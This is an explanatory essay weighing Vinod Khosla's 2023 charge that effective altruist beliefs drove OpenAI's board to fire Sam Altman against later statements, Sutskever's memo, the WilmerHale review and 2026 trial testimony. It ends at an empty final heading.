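# Vinod Khosla's 2023 attack on the OpenAI board's "religion of 'effective altruism'"

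## What Khosla wrote and the crisis he was writing about

On 20 November 2023 the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla published an op-ed attacking the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Three days earlier the board had fired OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Khosla, whose firm owned part of OpenAI, wrote that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good, could have set back the benefits the world stands to gain from artificial intelligence. The op-ed, *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, ran in The Information, a subscription news site for the technology industry.

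Part of the OpenAI directors' job was to put something else ahead of the investors. Directors of most companies would be failing at their job if they did this.

### A board with a duty to "humanity"

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that this would take billions of dollars of computing. On 11 March that year, OpenAI (2019) announced what it called a "capped-profit" company, a subsidiary that could take investors' money but limited their returns. The first investors could make up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

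The nonprofit's board controlled the capped-profit subsidiary, and OpenAI took some trouble to make investors notice. They signed agreements accepting that the subsidiary's duty to OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". The paperwork opened with big purple boxes to this effect. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the subsidiary, and those who did could not vote where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict. The terms had not softened by the year of the crisis. Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), an investor agreement dated 10 April, the duty to the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit, and investors accepted that there might never be one. (The caps have since gone: as OpenAI's *Our structure*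 explains, a restructuring in October 2025 gave all shareholders ordinary stock, and the nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation.)

The Economist's *Non-profit motives* described OpenAI's board as "answerable only to itself" and said its directors had to represent the interests of "humanity", whereas most boards represent financial backers. On 17 November 2023 the board had six members. Three were co-founders who still worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, co-founder and chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority remove any director without warning or a formal meeting. Three other directors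 had left earlier that year, so four votes were enough.

### What effective altruism is

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. The name dates from 2011. That October, William MacAskill, then a philosophy doctoral student at Oxford, wrote to colleagues at 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation he had co-founded, that they needed a word for people who try to live a "high impact" life. The word they had was "do-gooder", which he thought was terrible. According to Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023), a critical essay, more than a dozen people then brainstormed combinations of terms until they had a name for the movement.

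Part of the EA movement prioritizes reducing risks from advanced AI. The gravest is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. EA found an audience in Silicon Valley, and many of OpenAI's safety staff were early followers. But people didn't have to belong to the movement to worry about AI. In their 2019 post announcing the capped-profit subsidiary, Brockman and Sutskever listed dangers from AGI, including "machines pursuing goals misspecified by their operator" and malicious people subverting AI systems.

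### From the firing to the return

The board fired Altman over a video call around noon Pacific time on Friday 17 November. In a blog post quoted in Fortune's *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO* (2023), the board said it had concluded after a "deliberative review process" that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this hindered it in exercising its responsibilities. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chairman but kept him in his operational job, which he quit within hours.

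Investors spent the weekend trying to reverse the decision. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, and the investment firm Thrive Capital both wanted Altman back. On Saturday the directors reportedly agreed in principle to resign and then let the deadline pass. Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediating. The talks failed, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming site Twitch, as chief executive.

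On Monday 20 November Microsoft hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team. Of OpenAI's 770 employees, 745 signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board stepped down. One of them was Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman and now publicly apologised for his part in it. That afternoon Mathews (2023), in *OpenAI’s venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table*, reported that venture investors might sue if Altman did not return. The parties reached a deal late on Tuesday, and Altman was chief executive again by Wednesday 22 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, joined as chair, and the economist Larry Summers also joined.

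The Information posted Khosla's op-ed at 7:53 a.m. Pacific time on the Monday, when Altman was still out and the directors who had fired him were still in place. The board had publicly given one reason for firing him, his lack of candour, and had not mentioned effective altruism or the dangers of AI in its statement. Khosla may have heard more privately, but readers that morning had no other published account from the directors to check his explanation against.

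### The argument of the op-ed

Khosla opened by describing himself as "the first venture investor in OpenAI" and saying the weekend had illustrated his contention that "the wrong boards can damage companies". His example was Toner, whom he identified there only by her job title. He wrote that fancy titles like hers can lead to "a false sense of understanding" of how entrepreneurial innovation works.

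This is partly fair, since a senior post at a policy research centre is no evidence that its holder knows how to run a start-up. But the criticism applies to only one of the four directors who removed Altman. D'Angelo had co-founded and was running a technology company, McCauley was an entrepreneur, and Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI itself. The seat also may not have called for entrepreneurial skill. The board's task was to judge whether the company was serving its mission, and a researcher in security and emerging technology could plausibly help with that.

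In the sentence that made the op-ed notorious, Khosla wrote that the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism' and its misapplication" could have delayed the enormous good that AI stands to do. He left open whether the fault lay in the doctrine or in how the directors applied it. "Misapplication" suggests that effective altruism could be applied properly, and someone who believed in free medicine for the world's poor might well want to do so. But calling it a "religion" implies that evidence can't change its followers' beliefs, which is close to the opposite of how effective altruists describe their movement.

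According to Khosla, free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child were at stake. He traced this forecast to January 2012 in an interview eight months before the firing, *Vinod Khosla on how AI will 'free humanity'* (Albergotti, 2023). A skiing injury had kept him at home that month, and he wrote two blog posts asking whether the world needed doctors and teachers. He originally expected the change to take 25 years, but by 2023 he expected it sooner.

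Khosla then argued that the best companies are those whose founders both supply the vision and carry it out. He granted that "things can go wrong, and abuse happens", but held that "the benefits of good founders far outweigh the risks of bad ones". In the passages reprinted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of AI*, he called a large vision "axiomatically risky" but also "the sole lever by which the human condition has improved throughout history". He warned that academic talk of "nonsensical existential risk" could destroy that potential.

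This is a venture capitalist's reasoning, and Khosla had spelled out the arithmetic on stage five days earlier, in an interview published as Newcomer's *Two Titans on the Future of AI* (2023). A losing bet costs the investor only the stake, while a winning one can return a hundred times as much, so an investor can place fifty bets, lose forty-nine and still do well. That is sound for a portfolio of companies, but it does not help much with the question before OpenAI's board, which was whether this founder had been candid with his directors. It also works only because the loss on each bet is limited to the stake. An existential catastrophe has no such limit, and no later bets can make up for it, so Khosla's argument holds only if the chance of such a catastrophe is tiny.

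Khosla wrote that AI offered large benefits with "a minuscule chance of existential risk", and that the right comparison was with the steam engine and the internal combustion engine. Before engines, people had levers and pulleys, which only redirected human effort, and the energy came from the food people ate. Engines ran on coal and oil, so output could grow while human exertion fell. He called AI "the intellectual analog of these engines" because it multiplies expertise and knowledge, and can take people past the limits of the human brain. The analogy works well for the size of the benefits but less well for the risk, because steam engines don't pursue goals, and misdirected goals were the first concern OpenAI itself listed in 2019.

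Finally, Khosla ranked the dangers. The "vanishingly small" ones included a sentient AI destroying the world and an asteroid striking the earth. Biowarfare by America's adversaries was a medium risk. The "large and looming" ones were a technologically superior China, cyberwar, and persuasive AI that manipulates voters, probably starting with the American elections of 2024. So he was not dismissing danger from AI altogether, since AI could worsen several of the medium and large risks. The AI danger he ranked lowest was specifically a *sentient* AI, which leaves out systems that pursue a badly specified goal without feeling anything.

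### Three claims that need different evidence

The op-ed mixes three claims, about why the directors acted, what their action did, and how dangerous AI is. A reader can accept any one of them and reject the others.

Only the directors' statements, the company's documents and testimony under oath can settle the claim that belief in effective altruism drove the firing. The board defied its investors, but that is weak evidence for the claim, because OpenAI's rules gave every director the same duty to the mission, whether or not they believed in effective altruism.

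The headline's claim about consequences is stronger than the article's. According to the headline, the board "set back" the promise of AI. In the article, Khosla wrote that the directors' beliefs "could have" set it back, while according to the subheading, misplaced concern about existential risk "is impeding" human potential. Editors commonly write headlines, so it is fairer to hold Khosla to the article's wording. That wording is also much harder to refute, because on the Monday morning nobody knew whether OpenAI would survive the week, and many outcomes were possible. The headline's claim can be compared with what happened to OpenAI and to AI progress afterwards, but testing the article's claim means asking what would have happened if Altman had stayed away, possibly taking most of the staff and Microsoft's money with him.

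Khosla's claim about risk can be judged separately from the events of that weekend. Evidence on it comes from expert surveys and the behaviour of AI systems since 2023, not from the board's minutes. If existential risk from AI is as remote as an asteroid strike, directors who fired a chief executive to avert it made a serious mistake. If they fired him for some other reason, Khosla could be right about the risk and still have misdescribed the firing.

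### What Khosla had riding on it

The Information noted under Khosla's byline that his firm, Khosla Ventures, had invested in OpenAI. The firm put in $50 million in 2019, at a valuation of $1 billion, for 5% of the company. Mathews (2023), in *Vinod Khosla details how much his venture firm had on the line*, reported him saying that this was twice as large as any other initial investment he had made in 40 years. He told Lazarus (2026), in *OpenAI’s original VC bet*, that he had sent his fund's investors a letter of apology, the only one in the firm's history, admitting how "foolhardy" the deal looked. Returns were capped at 100 times the investment, so the $50 million could become at most $5 billion, a figure he cited cheerfully on stage two days before the firing.

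His description of himself as the first *venture* investor is accurate. The qualifier matters because Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, had put money in through his charitable foundation and, on the same stage that day, called himself "technically first money in".

By the time of the op-ed the stake was worth billions on paper, but as Mathews pointed out, the venture investors' shares could easily have become worthless if nearly the whole staff had followed Altman out. Khosla had partly protected himself. On the Sunday, according to DT Next's *Sam Altman is once in a generation CEO, will back him*, he posted on X that his firm wanted Altman back at OpenAI "but will back him in whatever he does next". Altman had reportedly told investors that he was planning a new AI company. Khosla also had a milder family interest, since his wife ran a nonprofit offering a free AI tutor and his son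 was working on an AI doctor.

None of this makes him wrong. He had hoped for AI doctors and teachers seven years before he invested in OpenAI, and he had publicly dismissed existential risk before the board fired Altman. His stake is a better reason to be careful with his account of the board than to doubt his views on AI, since he was a party to the dispute and wrote while it was still going on.

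His own remarks about OpenAI's structure are more awkward for him. On 15 November, two days before the firing, the journalist Eric Newcomer asked whether the nonprofit arrangement had worried him. "People get hung up on structure," Khosla replied, calling that the wrong way to look at a company that might change the world. Within the week, that structure had allowed four directors to put his largest investment at risk. He later admitted that his firm had invested without discussing or considering that the nonprofit board, not Altman, was ultimately in charge. He had been close enough to Altman to think something like the firing would not happen. "I probably should have worried about it," he said. "But I didn't." The op-ed blames the directors and their misguided beliefs, but on his later account, part of the trouble was a power that the board had always held and that OpenAI had spelled out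 to investors in purple boxes.

Khosla did not soften the charge after Altman returned. At a Fortune conference on 12 December, he spoke of "misinformed board members applying the wrong religion instead of making rational decisions" (Robison, 2023, *Legendary Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla says the existential risk*). He no longer spoke of "misapplication" and now faulted the religion itself. He repeated the comparison with an asteroid, said the threat from China was orders of magnitude greater, and called the risk from sentient AI "not worthy of a conversation". At the same event, Hoffman described the firing as "a failure of board governance", which assumes nothing about what the directors believed. Khosla also said that OpenAI was "much better off today than it was a month ago", which is hard to reconcile with his op-ed's headline.

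## Why the board fired Altman: statements, documents and sworn testimony

Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever voted to fire Altman. Khosla's explanation is correct only if at least some of them acted on effective altruist beliefs. Two of the four had close ties to the movement.

### Who on the board was an effective altruist

Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, an EA-aligned foundation and the biggest funder of AI safety work. In 2017 the foundation pledged $30 million to OpenAI, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, took a seat on OpenAI's board. McCauley was a trustee of the British arm of Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several of effective altruism's main organisations.

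The evidence tying the other two, D'Angelo and Sutskever, to effective altruism is thin. Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, published within days of Altman's return, gives a rough measure based on mentions on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Toner's name had come up 87 times, McCauley's 24 times and D'Angelo's not once. These counts measure how well known someone is in the movement, not what they believe, but zero is very low for a director of a company that effective altruists cared about so much. The news site Semafor had alleged that D'Angelo had "deep ties" to the movement, mostly because he had worked at Facebook with Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's funder, and sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company. Semafor included Sutskever because his views on AI were generally sympathetic to EA, a standard that Obsolete noted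 would also include Alan Turing.

Before the firing, OpenAI told the technology site VentureBeat that none of its directors were effective altruists, a denial that Gizmodo also quoted. That statement is hard to reconcile with Toner's and McCauley's careers, unless the term covers only people who apply it to themselves.

Firing Altman took four votes, so neither Toner and McCauley nor D'Angelo and Sutskever could have done it without the other pair. Effective altruism could therefore have been decisive even if only two directors believed in it, provided it determined how those two voted.

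### Three possible motives

Khosla attributes the firing to ideology. In his account, the directors thought AI was so dangerous that they wanted OpenAI to slow down, and Altman was in the way. If that is right, they would have wanted Altman gone even if he had told them everything.

A simpler explanation is that the directors fired Altman because they had concluded he was misleading them, and would have done so even if OpenAI's work had nothing to do with AI.

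Distrust and ideology may both have played a part. The directors may have distrusted Altman and taken that distrust more seriously because they thought he was building something dangerous. This mixed explanation is harder to test than the others, since it predicts complaints about honesty, as distrust does, and some talk of danger, as ideology does. The best evidence for it would be complaints about Altman's honesty on safety, or a willingness to accept consequences of removing him that would make no sense at a company that made spreadsheet software.

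### What the directors and the company said

The board's announcement gave Altman's lack of candour as the reason for firing him and said that OpenAI was "deliberately structured to advance our mission". The directors issued another statement that Sunday. Field, in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, quotes it as blaming Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency" for undermining the board's ability to supervise the company. It also described the firing as the only way to defend OpenAI's mission. Neither statement gave an example of what Altman had concealed, so Khosla and others could easily supply a motive of their own. The references to the mission are little help in identifying the motive, since every director had a duty to it.

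People who had spoken to the board said that safety was not the reason. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff on the Saturday that the firing had nothing to do with the company's safety practices and came from a breakdown in communication between Altman and the directors. On the Monday, the day of Khosla's op-ed, the interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, wrote on X that he had checked the board's reasoning before taking the job. The board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety", he wrote, and he would not have taken the job without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models. Shear was relying on what the directors told him, and the word "specific" does not rule out a more general disagreement about safety. Still, directors who wanted to slow the company down would have had little reason to promise him that support.

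The board's choice of successors is mixed evidence for Khosla's account. It first picked Murati, who ran OpenAI's research and product teams and had overseen ChatGPT, a strange choice for anyone trying to slow the company down. It then picked Shear, who fits the account better because he had written two months earlier that if AI development was going at a speed of ten, it should be going at one or two.

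Toner and McCauley gave their reasons in more detail six months later. In a May 2024 article in The Economist, they wrote that Altman's "long-standing patterns of behaviour" had undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols. They said senior leaders had told the board that he cultivated "a toxic culture of lying". That month, Toner said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that Altman had withheld information for years and in some cases had lied outright to the board. By her account, he had not told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that after she published a paper he disliked, he lied to other directors to try to get her off the board.

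Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, replied in The Economist a few days later. They did not accept the account and wrote that they had found Altman forthcoming in months of almost daily contact. They also cited an outside review, which they said had rejected the idea that any concern about AI safety required replacing him.

All these people had an interest in how the firing was explained. Toner and McCauley had been publicly blamed for nearly wrecking a company, and saying that Altman had lied to them was a better defence than saying they had been afraid of AI. Taylor and Summers had to justify keeping Altman as chief executive. But the two sides disagreed about whether he deserved to be fired, and neither said that the directors had acted on an ideology.

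### The WilmerHale review

A special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct the outside review. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI announced the outcome on 8 March 2024. WilmerHale found that a "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the old board had led to the firing. It concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond, and that their decision had not come from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances.

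This comes close to directly denying what Khosla wrote, since "the pace of development" is what a board of zealous effective altruists would have objected to. It also comes from investigators who had little reason to flatter the old board. But OpenAI had a commercial reason to want safety ruled out as the cause, since customers might not buy from a company whose own directors thought its products unsafe. Outsiders can't check the investigators' reasoning, because OpenAI published only a summary, not a report. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director and the mother of four of Elon Musk's children, later testified that she found this "more concerning than anything else" about the aftermath, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

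### Sutskever's memo

The most important document from before the firing is a 52-page memo by Sutskever. It became public through a lawsuit in which Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the company's charitable purpose. Musk's lawyer questioned Sutskever about the memo in a deposition on 1 October 2025.

On the first page of the memo, Sutskever accuses Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and of undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Sutskever confirmed that this had been his view and that he had thought the right response was "termination". He sent the memo to the three independent directors by disappearing email. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions about him] disappear".

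Sutskever said that the independent directors had asked for the memo, and that the request had most likely come from D'Angelo. This is awkward for Khosla's argument because Sutskever, who wrote the case against Altman, and D'Angelo, who probably commissioned it, were the two directors with the weakest links to effective altruism.

Murati's complaints also do not fit Khosla's account. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from her, and her complaints were about how Altman ran the company. In a list she wrote in September 2022, apparently for Altman, she objected to "constant panic" and to priorities that kept changing. In testimony that Field reports, she called her concerns "completely management related".

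The memo is weaker as proof of what Altman did. Sutskever named several people who could have confirmed or denied its stories, and he admitted he had not spoken to them. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He had fully believed what Murati told him, and had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". But the directors had the memo's 52 pages on lying and mismanagement in front of them, so despite its poor sourcing it can still show what was on their minds, which is what matters for Khosla's claim.

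Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for at least a year. He said he had been waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left in 2023. The remaining directors happened to include two people from the EA movement. The change in membership helps explain the timing of the vote and why it could succeed, but not why Sutskever wanted to hold it.

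### Under oath in Oakland

The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026, and jurors heard from most of the people involved. Toner testified by video that the decision began when Sutskever came to her with his concerns. She said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour to do with "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. She was used to the board being poorly informed, so this did not surprise her, but it convinced her that Altman did not want to help the directors oversee him. Zilis, who was still on the board at the time of the launch and had no known EA sympathies, said the whole board had been extremely concerned about not being told.

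Piedmont Exedra reported that McCauley described "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior staff. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. In recorded testimony, Murati described a similar worry that Altman would tell one colleague one thing and the next "completely the opposite", according to the Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). But she had also wanted him back, because the company was in danger of falling apart and she did not trust the board's process.

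Musk's lawyer said that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all sworn that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them, and asked him whether he agreed. Altman said he did not know what they had said but did not agree with it, the Mendocino Voice reported. When the lawyer asked whether he had misled people in business, he replied "I do not think so", according to DW.

None of these trial reports mentions a witness naming effective altruism as a reason for the firing. Witnesses rarely volunteer a discreditable motive, so Toner and McCauley's silence proves little. Sutskever's and Murati's testimony is stronger evidence. Both had turned against the board by the Monday and signed the letter demanding that it resign. Both could have excused their own part in the affair by saying that two ideologues had led everyone else astray, but neither did. Sutskever was also testifying against his financial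 interest when he called OpenAI's chief executive a liar, since Reuters put his stake in the company at about $7 billion.

OpenAI won the case on 18 May, when Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted an advisory jury's verdict for Altman and dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. Those claims were about whether Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a money-making business without Musk's knowledge, so the court could reject them without deciding why four directors had fired Altman in 2023 or whether he had lied to them.

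### The evidence on Khosla's side

Khosla had argued that the wrong boards can damage companies, and Sutskever came to agree. He said in his deposition that the process that led to Altman's removal was rushed "because the board was inexperienced". When OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked what it was inexperienced in, he answered, "In board matters." WilmerHale's criticism of the hurried timetable supports his account. This is a serious charge against the directors, but it concerns their competence rather than their beliefs.

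Toner's views fit the charge of ideology more closely. In October 2023 she co-wrote *Decoding Intentions*, a paper on how governments and companies can show that their statements about AI are sincere. It praised Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, for holding back its chatbot Claude, and contrasted this with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off. An OpenAI director was saying in print that a competitor had behaved more responsibly than her own company. Sutskever thought this "not far from obviously inappropriate" and at one point supported removing her from the board. So weeks before the firing, the two directors supposedly united by their fear of AI were on opposite sides of an argument about AI safety. The paper also gave Toner a more ordinary grievance, if she is right that Altman lied to her colleagues in response to it.

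After the firing, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it *would* be consistent, in even blunter terms. Her answer was a defensible reading of OpenAI's documents, though it must have sounded like fanaticism to an investor. The mission does not require OpenAI to survive and build AGI itself, and in its Charter the company even promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that gets close to AGI first, and to help it instead. Sutskever himself could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, though his answer at the time was "definitely" no. Distrust of Altman alone does not explain her remark well, because a director who only thought him dishonest would still have been appalled at the prospect of losing the company.

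On the weekend after the firing, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over the risks of the technology. The Information noted when the deposition came out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, might have ended up running both companies. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea, that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and that Toner seemed the most supportive. He did not know whether she or Anthropic had made the first approach. Toner wrote, in a post quoted in the Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*, that she "wasn't the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen" and that he was wrong about the others' support.

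Whoever is right, the merger talks were extremely brief and came after the vote. They show what the directors would consider once staff and investors had revolted, when an offer of experienced management may have looked like a rescue. They would be much better evidence of why the board fired Altman if someone had planned the merger beforehand, but Sutskever's testimony does not suggest that anyone had.

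Eddy asked Sutskever whether Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, whether Open Philanthropy was associated with Karnofsky, and whether Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder and Dario's sister. Sutskever had "vague knowledge" of the first link and agreed that Karnofsky and Amodei were married. Neither used the words "effective altruism" in this exchange, and Eddy moved on to Toner's paper without asking whether these connections had influenced the vote.

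Several of the directors' complaints were about safety reviews. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that in winter 2022 Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later found that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. Murati said under oath that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board, and she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

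These complaints do not contradict WilmerHale's finding about product safety. The directors could have thought a particular model harmless and still objected to false reports about who had approved it. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify on nonprofit governance, made the same point about the launch of GPT-4 Turbo, arguing that if Altman had falsely said the model needed no safety review, the board could not accept the false statement even if the model turned out to be safe.

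How much such a falsehood matters depends on what a director thinks AI might do. McCauley did not see a skipped review as sloppy paperwork, as someone who regards AI as ordinary software might. She testified to growing doubts about the board's oversight at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". In the early hours of the Monday, Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and did not want his "hand on agi". Her account is second-hand, and she was by then trying to get him reinstated, but it is the nearest thing to a record of the directors' thinking from that night. It fits the mixed explanation better than either of the others, because the objection she described was to Altman's control of AGI, with no mention of how fast anyone was building it.

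Toner's and McCauley's background in effective altruism may well have made them take that danger more seriously and more willing to risk the company over it. But they could have reached the same view without the movement. Sutskever, who had no documented tie to it, testified that the way Altman behaved did not help with any "grand goal", and he counted building AGI safely among such goals.

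## How commentators responded and the wider backlash against effective altruism

Commentators who explained the firing in November 2023 had no memo, depositions or outside review to rely on. Their articles are evidence of how the charge against effective altruism was received and spread, but they can't establish whether it was true.

### Those who blamed effective altruism

Khosla was not the first to make the charge. About an hour before his op-ed appeared, Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, had already connected the movement with the crisis in a Fortune newsletter. He compared OpenAI with FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been the most famous effective altruist until his fraud came to light. Roberts also quoted Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, who wrote that if this was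 "some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had "torched $80B of value". ("Decel" is an insult for people who want to slow technology down.)

Armstrong qualified his claim with "if", and Roberts admitted that it was hard to know how much effective altruism had contributed. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, ran the headline *Effective Altruism Contributed To The Fiasco At OpenAI*, but wrote below it only that the board's safety concerns "may" be the real story. Khosla hedged about the consequences of the directors' beliefs but stated as fact that they held them.

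Semafor's article on the AI industry's turn against effective altruism focused more on competence. It described the movement as having a "strange detachment from practical expertise" and said its followers seemed "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms". Khosla also blamed the movement, but for fanaticism rather than ineptitude.

The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* gives the fullest version of Khosla's explanation. It starts from OpenAI executive Brad Lightcap's statement that the firing was not a response to "malfeasance". It reasons that if Altman had done nothing wrong, the complaint about his candour must have been a pretext, and the real motive was ideology and "the exiling of perceived heretics". But Lightcap had also ruled out OpenAI's safety practices as a reason in the same message, which the argument omits. The article also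 identifies the ideology by the belief that superintelligent AI might wipe out humanity. By that standard Altman shared it, since he had signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI that May.

Orlowski (2023), in *Sam Altman and the cult of effective altruism*, got more of the facts wrong. He wrote that OpenAI "was founded on the principles of EA" and that its board consisted of EA enthusiasts, but only two of the six directors were. He also called the week the movement's "first high-profile brush with reality", although FTX had collapsed a year earlier.

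Like Hoffman, who blamed the board's governance, other critics faulted the board for reasons that didn't depend on its directors' ideology or beliefs about AI. According to a commentary in Fortune (2023), Toner's paper created a conflict of interest, and she should have resigned first if she felt strongly about writing it.

### The objections

Obsolete made the most direct objection, pointing out that half of the directors who fired Altman held senior positions at multi-billion-dollar companies they had co-founded and had only shallow ties to effective altruism. It questioned whether the other two could have turned them into "incompetent recluses". This is a good answer to Semafor's complaint about inexperience, but a weaker one to Khosla, because the vote would have failed without the two directors who did have strong ties.

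Obsolete also pointed out that Semafor had not disclosed its own link to Bankman-Fried. He had supplied $10 million of the $25 million Semafor raised before its launch, and had once been its biggest outside investor. The Semafor article did disclose that he had backed a prediction market popular with effective altruists.

Scientific American's opinion piece *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* gave a quite different account of the week. It said the story was that "a conspiracy of extremely rich people", including Khosla, had defeated a nonprofit because they disliked a personnel decision. The piece is right about who won, but "conspiracy" leaves out the 745 employees who threatened to resign. These employees also had money at stake, since the firing had derailed a sale of their shares at a valuation of $86 billion. Knowing who won also does not explain why the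 directors acted, and the piece concedes that nobody outside knew.

Khosla had billions at stake, which is a reason to check the op-ed's argument but doesn't refute it. His claim about the directors' motives would need the same evidence if someone with no financial stake had made it.

### What effective altruists concluded

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism, told reporters that the board had power "on paper", which was how Altman had presented it. In practice, he said in remarks quoted by DailyAI, "a very large amount of power seems to reside with Altman personally", and with the employees and Microsoft. Altman had told Bloomberg that June that the board could fire him and that this was important. Ord said it turned out that the board couldn't, "and that was bad".

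Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has put millions into EA-linked nonprofits and AI start-ups, told Semafor that the crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" and that the world should not rely on them. His wording lends Khosla some support because it implies that OpenAI's structure was partly the movement's project, when OpenAI was denying that it had any effective altruists on its board. But Tallinn was describing the governance scheme, and his remark is not evidence of why the four directors voted as they did.

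If companies can't be trusted to restrain themselves, the obvious alternative is to restrain them by law. Within two years, US officials were accusing the effective altruism movement of seeking such laws.

### A backlash that was already under way

Effective altruism grew steadily until FTX collapsed in November 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried had been the movement's public face and one of its biggest donors, and he had justified making a fortune by saying he would give it away. After his conviction, critics who accused effective altruists of dangerous self-righteousness had a well-known example to cite.

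The parallel between FTX and OpenAI is poor. As Obsolete pointed out, the events were almost the reverse of each other. In April 2018, EA-aligned employees at Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, tried to force him out over his dishonesty and reckless risk-taking. They lacked the power to do so and resigned en masse. They also warned the Centre for Effective Altruism, but he remained a trustee of its US branch until 2019. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, had the formal power to remove a chief executive they distrusted. Someone who thinks FTX needed a board willing to act on such warnings can't consistently criticize OpenAI's directors for acting, but can criticize them for acting so badly.

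The association had also become a problem inside OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal reported that effective altruism had affected the company's internal politics for months, particularly after the jury found Bankman-Fried guilty. Two days before the firing, executives in a Slack channel that included Sutskever were discussing how to distance OpenAI from the movement.

Meanwhile, a loose rival movement had emerged called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a play on effective altruism. Its supporters want AI developed as fast as possible and see calls for caution as harmful. In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which shares much of e/acc's outlook. He listed "existential risk" among the names of a decades-long "demoralization campaign" against technology, and argued that slowing AI down would cost lives that AI could have saved. Khosla's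 op-ed five weeks later has the same structure, weighing the benefit of free doctors against a risk he calls "nonsensical".

Altman's firing brought e/acc to a much larger audience, and the Scientific American piece called his return "a resounding victory" for its followers. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* criticized the industry more broadly, arguing that both effective altruism and e/acc put only "a thin philosophical veneer" on Silicon Valley's usual impulses.

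### What "religion" alleges

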